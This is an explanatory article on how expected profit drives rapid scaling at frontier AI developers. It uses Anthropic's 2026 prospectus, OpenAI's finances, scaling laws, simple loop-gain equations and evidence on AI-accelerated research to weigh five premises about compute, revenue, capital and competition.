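# Race dynamics in frontier AI: how expected profit drives rapid scaling

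## The claim and the terms it uses

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The best-known American ones in 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. "Race dynamics" are the pressures these companies put on one another to build more powerful models sooner. AI safety researchers worry about these pressures because a company that fears falling behind may shorten its testing or release a system it does not yet understand well.

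One common explanation for the rapid scaling of frontier AI is commercial. Companies buy computing power to improve their models, they and their investors expect better models to earn more, and those expected earnings help companies raise money for more computing power. This cycle is the investment-to-profit loop. On this account, competition makes the loop hard to leave, because if a company pauses to reduce a risk, its rivals carry on.

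Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a frontier AI company's finances. It is the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so Anthropic's accounts have to be the main example here, though Anthropic may not be typical.

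### Who pays whom

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the machines they use. Their biggest providers are the hyperscalers, companies that build and rent out data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google also develops AI. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale also rent out capacity. CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 with its data centres and chips as collateral, Quartz reported. All of these providers buy or lease chips, many of them from Nvidia. Other chip suppliers include AMD and Broadcom.

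The money at the start of the chain comes from investors. Until Anthropic's listing, these were venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds (state investment funds) and large technology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Lenders also supply some of the money, often indirectly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a company created solely for the deal borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backstops the debt.

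The roles overlap heavily. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and build or sell models that compete with it. Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The funding can be an investment, a loan or a lease, according to DW. More than two companies can be involved. Fortune (2025) traced money from Nvidia to OpenAI, from OpenAI to a cloud company in which Nvidia also holds shares, and from there back to Nvidia for chips. In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering guaranteeing the financing of an OpenAI data centre, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

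### One dollar, from an investor and back

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some of those six companies sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so part of their money will come back to them as payment.

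Anthropic has probably already committed the pension fund's dollar to renting data centres. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune's (2026) report on an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company must therefore book much of its capacity before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* stresses. Its contract with Amazon commits it to spending at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. These commitments are spread over many years. Of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic had committed to purchases and leases by November, about $70 billion falls due within twelve months.

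Amazon spends its share of the dollar on buildings, chips and power connections. This is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets. Amazon pays for a chip up front and earns the price back in rent over the years the chip stays useful. Anthropic pays the rent and, under most of these contracts, never owns the chip. In return it gets compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists the bill as cloud fees, data-centre costs, equipment leases and energy.

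Anthropic can use the compute in two main ways, for training and for inference. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its first phase, pre-training, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. A later phase, reinforcement learning, adjusts them further according to how well the model does on tasks such as mathematics or programming. The company pays for all of this before the model earns anything. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that of each dollar Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, about 27 cents went on serving paying customers, at most 7 cents on free users, and at least 66 cents on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

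Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that the model reads or writes. Other customers pay a monthly subscription. Of each dollar customers pay, Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving them, so its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that direct cost, is about 85 per cent. It spends roughly another 19 cents on partner fees and marketing, and a good part of that goes to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

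A gross margin leaves out the cost of training, which is why a company can have a very high one and still lose money. Once Anthropic had paid for research, salaries and the rest, it had spent about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue in that half-year, an operating loss of $693 million. (Its net loss was a startling $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge: investors hold notes that can turn into shares, and the notes had become more valuable. No cash left the company.)

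Customers' money thus covered nearly all of the company's running costs, including new training, but not the much larger commitments for later years. Growing sales also close the loop in a second way, by persuading investors that future sales will be larger still, which leads them to invest more.

Much of what persuades investors is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. It is usually calculated by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains. For a fast-growing company, the result differs greatly from revenue booked over a year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail (2026), yet its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run rate is what a year would bring if every month matched the latest one, so a bad month or the loss of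 a large customer would lower it at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* reports a later figure that calls for further caution because it came from an unnamed source, reflected an unusually strong month and appeared shortly before a share sale.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The claim that expected profit drives rapid scaling can be set out as an argument:

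1. More compute yields more capable models.
2. More capable models earn more.
3. Expected earnings bring in capital before profits exist.
4. A lead over rivals is brief, so delay is costly.
5. One developer's pause does not stop its rivals.

Therefore each developer scales fast and avoids pausing.

Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a developer's version of the first premise. He said that performance rises with the length of training in reinforcement learning, as it already did in pre-training, and that in some published results the relation is log-linear. A model's score is then roughly *a* + *b* log₁₀(*C*), where *C* is the amount of training and *a* and *b* are constants. Each additional *b* points therefore requires ten times as much training, which is why the loop needs so much capital. If compute did not also get cheaper or training more efficient, steady progress would require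 exponentially growing spending.

The second premise has two readings. On the first, customers pay for what a model can do in absolute terms, so a developer in second place still earns more each time it improves. On the second, they pay mainly for the best model on offer, so an improvement that only keeps pace with rivals earns little. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, leaned towards the second reading when he attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to a weak spell relative to OpenAI and others. If he is right, the fourth premise has much more force.

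The third premise is about what investors believe. To pay for a data centre, they need only believe the first two premises, or believe that the next investor will, whether or not the premises are true. They do not need present profits either. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the compute it has ordered, compared with $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

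Only premises four and five involve rivals. A small example of the fourth came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to counter the momentum that OpenAI had gained with GPT-6 Astra. The fifth concerns a safety pause, a deliberate halt or delay to reduce risk. A developer may halt training or hold back a finished model, and it loses different things in each case. In both cases, the premise is that competitors keep going, so the pausing company bears all the losses from the pause while the danger from everyone else's models remains. A common rule, a limit on speed that binds all competing developers at once, would remove the fifth premise but leave the other four in place. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

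Amodei has come close to stating the conclusion himself, saying in the same interview that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But on the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment to be confident of safety, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The conclusion is best read as a claim that scaling is profitable, pausing loses money, and developers mostly act on these incentives. Neither a single pause nor a single hurried release would settle whether it is true.

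### Races, arms races, bubbles and AI-accelerated research

People often call the whole situation "the AI race", a phrase that covers several different things. In a race between firms, what each firm gains depends on its position relative to the others. The investment-to-profit loop can run without such a race. If only one company in the world could train frontier models, the first three premises could still hold exactly as they do now, and the company would keep buying compute for as long as it expected the extra earnings to exceed the extra cost.

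The monopolist would have far less reason to hurry. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month until a rival releases a better one in twelve months, whatever the first developer does. If that developer releases three months late, it loses $3 billion of the $12 billion. The monopolist faces no such deadline, so it collects the same $12 billion three months later. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the wait costs it about $300 million. These numbers are invented, but the tenfold difference between the two losses illustrates the pressure to hurry that premise four adds to the loop.

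The Apollo programme is the reverse case, a race without a profit loop. The United States wanted to land people on the Moon before the Soviet Union did, and it moved very fast. Congress paid for the programme out of taxes. The 1969 landing brought in no revenue that could pay for the next rocket. NASA's budget had already peaked in 1966, and the agency cancelled the last three landings it had planned.

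Apollo was a contest between states for prestige. An arms race between states, such as the one many observers see between the United States and China over AI, is funded in a similar way. Its aim is military or strategic advantage, so governments would have a reason to pay for AI even if no model ever made money. They will also give up commercial sales for that advantage, as when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China, regardless of what those sales were worth to Nvidia. Companies do cite the rivalry with China as a reason to move fast, so the arms race and the profit loop can both speed up development, but each needs its own evidence.

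Investors are in a financial bubble when they pay more for assets than the assets will ever earn, usually because they expect to resell them at a higher price. The loop runs on expected earnings, so it can continue whether or not those expectations turn out to be right. In a bubble, companies still buy real chips and train real models, but investors don't recover the money spent on them. Expectations can change quickly. Shortly before the listing, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Circular financing makes a bubble harder to detect, because a supplier's rising sales may be partly funded by money it provided to its customers.

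The last confusion is over the term "closing the loop", which AI developers use to mean AI that speeds up AI research, so that each model helps to build its successor. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. This cycle doesn't require customers, so a company that sold nothing could have it if it had other funding. But both cycles draw on the same compute budget. Anthropic cannot sell the chip time that Claude uses for the company's own research, and it told investors that its customers already wanted more compute than it had.

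## How expected revenue pays for larger training runs

Two equations describe the investment-to-profit loop. Let *t* be the cycle number, *C*(*t*) a developer's compute spending in cycle *t*, and *R*(*t*) its revenue in that cycle.

*R*(*t*+1) = *m* · *C*(*t*)

*C*(*t*+1) = *s* · *R*(*t*+1) + *E*(*t*+1)

In the first equation, *m* is the revenue that a dollar of compute brings in one cycle later. It covers premises one and two, since the compute has to improve a model and the better model has to sell. In the second, *s* is the share of revenue that the developer spends on compute, and *E* is outside capital, which investors and lenders supply because of what they expect to happen later (premise three).

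Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute and earns $15 billion in the next cycle, so *m*, the ratio of revenue to compute spending, is 1.5. If it puts 60 per cent of that revenue into compute, its customers have paid for $9 billion of new compute. To triple its compute spending to $30 billion, it needs the other $21 billion from investors.

The loop gain is the compute spending that one dollar of compute spending makes possible in the next cycle. Combining the two equations gives

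gain = *C*(*t*+1) / *C*(*t*) = *s* · *m* + *E*(*t*+1) / *C*(*t*)

which in the example is 0.9 + 2.1 = 3. The first term is the part that customers pay for. At 0.9 the developer's sales can't even keep its compute spending level, and getting bigger doesn't help: $30 billion of compute brings in $45 billion, which pays for $27 billion. So the investors who supply the $21 billion must expect *m* to rise, or expect the developer to need much less compute per dollar of sales one day.

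The loop delay is the length of one cycle, from paying for compute to spending the money it brought in. With a delay of *d* years, spending multiplies by gain^(1/*d*) each year. At a gain of 1.5, spending grows by 22 per cent a year if a cycle takes two years and by 125 per cent if it takes six months. A "tight" loop has both a short delay and a high gain. It needs both because, when the gain is below 1, spending shrinks faster with a shorter delay. At a gain of 0.9, it shrinks by 5 per cent a year with two-year cycles and by 19 per cent with six-month cycles.

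### From compute to capability

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, showed that language models improve predictably with more compute. The researchers trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The gain was small, but because it was predictable, a developer could train a few cheap models, extend the curve, and tell investors roughly how well an expensive model would predict text before anyone had paid for it.

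Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they built. From over 400 training runs they estimated

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model on nearly every test although both had used about the same compute. The exchange rate between money and capability thus depends on know-how, and it can improve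 without anyone spending more.

These laws describe how well models predict text, which isn't what customers pay for. They also assume there is always more good text to train on. Partly for these reasons, developers moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning and to inference-time compute, which means letting a finished model work longer on a question before it answers. OpenAI made the shift public in September 2024 with its model o1. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning before answering.

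Spending on longer reasoning suits the loop well. Unlike pre-training, it costs the developer nothing until a customer sends a query, and customers who pay by the token pay for the extra tokens too. Revenue follows this spending within weeks.

The usual measure of overall progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. No single test works for long, because models soon score close to full marks on it. The index therefore combines many tests in a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024. A point has no meaning on its own, and the index reflects everything developers do, including improving methods and data, so it can't show how much of the rise came from compute.

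Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs that produced its models. In principle, a company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments and could put more of its compute into the final run. Epoch AI checked this against the listing documents of two Chinese developers and found that MiniMax fit the pattern but Z.ai did not. Because it had data on only three companies, it called the evidence inconclusive.

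The first premise is still the best supported of the three. The curves have held over many orders of magnitude and for several kinds of compute, but they don't set a fixed price for a given level of usefulness.

### From capability to revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, then about twelvefold to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but the 2026 interim figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

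OpenAI has published no prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked and show revenue of $13.07 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron reported the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

The other revenue figures are run rates. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave a series of them for the company in January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced its May figure along with a $65 billion funding round.

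| Company | Date | Run rate | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | $2 billion | Friar |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Friar |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | Friar |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 | about $9 billion | Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | over $65 billion | an unnamed source |

The last two run rates, including the anonymous one, roughly match the revenue reported in the prospectus. Anthropic booked $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of $46 billion a year, and $17.0 billion in the third, a pace of $68 billion. But if July alone brought in $5.4 billion, as the anonymous source's figure implies, August and September averaged only about $5.8 billion each, so most of the third quarter's growth had happened by the end of July.

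Comparing the two companies is harder. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. A company that counted only what the cloud company passed on would report less revenue for identical sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would look closely at this accounting choice.

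The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observed that developers' revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capability. At that rate, a five-point gain slightly more than doubles revenue.

This correlation doesn't show that better models caused the revenue growth. The index has risen by about 15 points a year while Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, so any quantity that grew steadily over the same years would fit just as well. OpenAI's run rate only tripled each year as its models rose on the same index, so a tenfold increase in its revenue came with a gain of far more than 15 points. Anthropic also found new ways to sell, such as the marketplaces, which accounted for only 11 per cent of its revenue in 2023. Revenue also improves the models, because it pays for the compute used to develop the next one. Index scores and revenue would therefore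 rise together even if customers cared mostly about something else, such as price or reliability.

Anthropic is short of compute. When a company has to ration its product, new chips raise revenue even if the model stays the same, because the company can serve people who were waiting. The equation's *m* includes this effect, so a high *m* is not by itself evidence for premise two.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144 per cent in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The AI Futures relation implies growth of about 78 per cent a quarter when models improve by 15 index points a year, so Anthropic was far above that rate in the second quarter and well below it in the third. There is no sign that its models had stopped improving. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million,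 but growth would still have been only about 52 per cent without them. Understanding AI raised the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. thezvi blamed stronger rivals and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right, premise two still holds on its second reading, that customers pay mainly for the best model, but saturation would be a much bigger problem for the premise.

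Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one (Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). An elasticity of one means a 10 per cent price cut raises use by about 10 per cent, which leaves spending almost unchanged. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. If demand responds as those estimates suggest, a saving like that won't add much revenue until customers give AI new kinds of work.

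Existing customers do seem to be spending more. For every $100 they spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same customers were spending about $900 by September 2026, including those who had cut back or left, according to The Indian Express. This is better evidence for premise two than total revenue, because new customers can't account for the increase. But it doesn't show whether the increase came from better models or from firms using the same model more widely. More capable models have clearly come with much higher revenue over several years, but the connection is loose from one quarter to the next.

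### From revenue back to compute

In February 2026, Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it had to rely on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections, which put the 2025 loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at $5.2 billion. The prospectus now gives better figures, including a 2025 operating loss, a somewhat broader measure, of $8.06 billion. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2024 and 58 per cent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

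The figures below compare Anthropic's compute costs with its revenue. Those for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures.

| Period | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| July–December 2025 | $3.43 billion | $5.00 billion | 146% |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
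| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% |

If one treats each half-year as a cycle, the $2.33 billion spent on compute in early 2025 led to $3.43 billion of revenue in the next half-year, so *m* was about 1.5. In the next cycle *m* rose to about 3.3, while the loop gain fell from 2.1 to 1.8, meaning that compute spending grew a little more slowly in 2026. The source of the money also changed. In 2025 the compute bill alone was larger than revenue, so investors had to pay for much of it. By the first half of 2026 revenue was nearly twice the compute bill.

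The half-year cycle is an assumption. Anthropic attributes part of its rising revenue per compute dollar to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, which suggests a longer cycle. If each cycle lasted a full year, *m* for the first half of 2026 would be 7 instead of 3.3. Compute spending would still have grown 3.8-fold over the year, because the cycle length only affects how that growth is divided into cycles.

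Anthropic still holds most of the money it has raised from investors. By thezvi's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to the research firm Sacra, its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a net outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. But Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its compute commitments before December 2030, and data-centre owners want some assurance that it can pay. Outside capital gives them that assurance long before Anthropic spends it. Premise three therefore holds for Anthropic, though investors' expectations now mainly support its commitments to buy later compute, while sales cover most of its current costs.

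OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, close to Anthropic's $2.76. It has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That increase matches the gain of 3 in the worked example, and the spending is about four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Its available computing power had already grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. It will be hard to judge whether OpenAI's sales have caught up with its compute, as Anthropic's did, until it publishes accounts for 2026.

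The two companies also seem to have divided their compute differently. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 62 per cent went to something other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026. The Anthropic figures include free users and the company's own use of Claude, so the research share is lower. As money came in, Anthropic put a larger share of its compute into uses that bring in no immediate revenue. It did this while turning away paying customers, whom a company seeking only this year's profit would have served first.

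In the third quarter, Anthropic paid more to get compute sooner. About half of its compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity on short-term contracts, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra's figures. Renting machines that already existed shortened Anthropic's loop delay but lowered *m*. The company expects to rent even more this way in the near term.

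### If investors lose patience, or customers do

Some observers expect the loop to weaken once funding becomes scarce. Investors would then want profits soon, and a developer would have its staff build products such as customer-service agents instead of training ever larger models. Cutting back on training could raise short-term profits substantially. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If it had spent nothing on these and sold just as much, it would have made an operating profit of over $5 billion instead of a loss.

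When money is tight, *E* in the equations falls to zero and the gain falls to *s* · *m*. The developer in the worked example then has a gain of 0.9, so it has to shrink. Anthropic's gain would have been about 1.8 in early 2026, at least on paper, so it could have kept growing without new investors, but more slowly than its commitments require. Google can also pay for AI with profits from its other businesses, though such profits have limits. Meta also has other profitable businesses, but in October 2026 it was seeking up to $95 billion from investors in its largest share sale ever, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

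The objection also assumes that developers must choose between scaling and products. Anthropic calls its business model "pay-for-intelligence", and if customers do pay for capability, cutting research would soon cut sales. A shortage of funding would probably greatly slow developers that depend on investors, but it is less clear that it would change what they try to build. Nobody has seen a proper test of this. Investors sold AI shares in the autumn of 2026, but around the same time SpaceX signed a deal worth about $40 billion to lease equipment, Hindustan Times reported.

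The other worry is that revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. A firm may pay for AI for a year or two before it knows whether the tools make it more productive. If the gains disappoint, today's *m* is too high. Many of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, so they can cut spending quickly, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some customers may also be start-ups paying their Claude bills with venture capital, in which case part of what the equations count as *R* is indirectly *E*.

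Some evidence does suggest that the products work for customers, since firms rarely widen a trial that has failed. Existing customers' spending rose ninefold in a year. Over half of Anthropic's larger customers also used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But enthusiasm can spread through a company before anyone has measured the results, and a ninefold rise in one year leaves little time to measure them.

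A lag like this is dangerous mainly because developers order compute based on expected sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* quotes Amodei as saying early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold. If Anthropic's third-quarter growth continued for a year, its revenue would grow about 4.6-fold. The company isn't close to bankruptcy, with $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. Still, the loop can get into trouble without losing customers if sales grow more slowly than compute orders did.

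### When AI does the research

If AI speeds up AI research, a developer gets its next model sooner, which shortens the loop delay. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, having AI improve its own successors is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It gave a range of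 about 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of it, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, summarises METR's several reasons for doubt. The speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic might have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. METR's staff disagreed on some points. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, which makes it hard for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which McCandlish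 defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help others go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic's assessment changed quickly over the same weeks. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In September it had found no sustained doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 that it had determined it had met it. A day before that determination, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, rather than on what it has observed in current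 ones. METR's central estimate agrees with Anthropic's expectation of a doubling.

One of METR's findings bears directly on premise one. It said it could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. The extra speed, in other words, did not come from larger training runs. Gan's model offers a way to think about this. In it, capability advances at the pace

φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^ε

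where *K* is all the compute a developer has, *x* the share it gives to capability research, *F* the capability it has reached, and φ(*F*) how productive research is when a model of that capability helps with it. In the baseline, ε is one half, so doubling research compute raises the pace by only 41 per cent. But φ grows tenfold over the period Gan studies. These values are assumptions, chosen to match one scenario by the AI Futures Project. They do show how progress can speed up without a larger budget, and if that happens, a dollar of compute buys more capability and *m* may rise.

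AI can shorten the delay more when research takes up more of it. Take an 18-month cycle with nine months of research and nine months of waiting for capacity and customers. If AI doubles the speed of the research, the cycle falls to 13.5 months. With a gain of 1.5 per cycle, compute spending then grows by 43 per cent a year instead of 31. That increase is far less than a doubling, and each further speed-up of the research helps less. Anthropic can avoid some of the wait for capacity by paying short-term prices, as it did in the third quarter. It can't similarly shorten the time a bank or a hospital takes to test a new model before relying on it.

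## Whether an AI model earns back what it cost

A frontier developer can lose money every year even if every model it sells makes a profit. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both suggest that their companies are in this position. One year's accounts aren't enough to check their claims, because they subtract the cost of building the next model from the income from the current one.

### A profitable model inside a loss-making company

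Amodei explained the idea on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, when Anthropic's run rate was about $5 billion. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss accounts), an essay about the interview, quotes his example. A developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the developer also spends $1 billion training a successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025. The next model, trained in 2025, costs $10 billion.

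| Year | Income from the last model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's loss keeps growing because each new model costs ten times as much as the last. More generally, suppose a model costs *C* and earns *r* · *C* the following year, when the company spends *g* · *C* on its successor. The model's profit is (*r* − 1) · *C*, but the company's result for that year is (*r* − *g*) · *C*, so the company makes money only if *r* is greater than *g*. If each new model in the example cost only twice as much as the last, the company would break even every year after the first.

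The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. Amodei included it in an early 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In that version, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses $7 billion in the year it earns that revenue, because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

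Understanding AI illustrates the same pattern with a growing chain of shops. Each new shop loses $5,500 in its first month and makes money later. When the owner opens four at once, the chain loses a record $14,500 that month, even though its oldest shop earns $6,500. An analyst who looked only at the total would think the business was failing.

The comparison with shops makes AI companies look better than they should in one respect. A new model takes most of the old model's customers, whereas a new shop across town doesn't draw customers away from the first. A shop can take ten years to earn back what it cost, but a model has to do so before a better one replaces it, so the whole argument depends on how soon that happens.

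### GPT-5's four months

No developer publishes accounts for a single model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tried to reconstruct them for OpenAI's GPT-5 from press reports and the company's own statements. Epoch AI, which published the study with the newsletter Exponential View, discloses that it does business with OpenAI and Anthropic. Because revenue figures exist only for OpenAI as a whole, Sevilla and colleagues counted all of its revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out.

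OpenAI took in about $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. Revenue in between averaged about $1.5 billion a month, or roughly $6 billion over the four months. Sevilla and colleagues used a reported margin for all of 2025 to calculate the year's inference cost, then assigned GPT-5's period a share in proportion to revenue. That share was about $4 billion, including the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

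This leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a gross margin of about 30 per cent. These figures are from the March 2026 revision. The original January version had a lower inference cost and a margin of about 50 per cent, a figure many articles still repeat.

Running a model also takes staff (about $1 billion), marketing ($0.5 billion) and offices, lawyers and administration ($0.2 billion). After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, not counting research or the share of revenue it owes Microsoft, which is reportedly about 20 per cent, or $1.2 billion over the period. Sevilla and colleagues left out Microsoft's share because they see it as dividing the proceeds between two companies rather than as a cost of running AI. Microsoft's position is unusual because it is one of OpenAI's investors and also, according to Cape Fear Advisors, received close to half of everything OpenAI spent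 in 2025.

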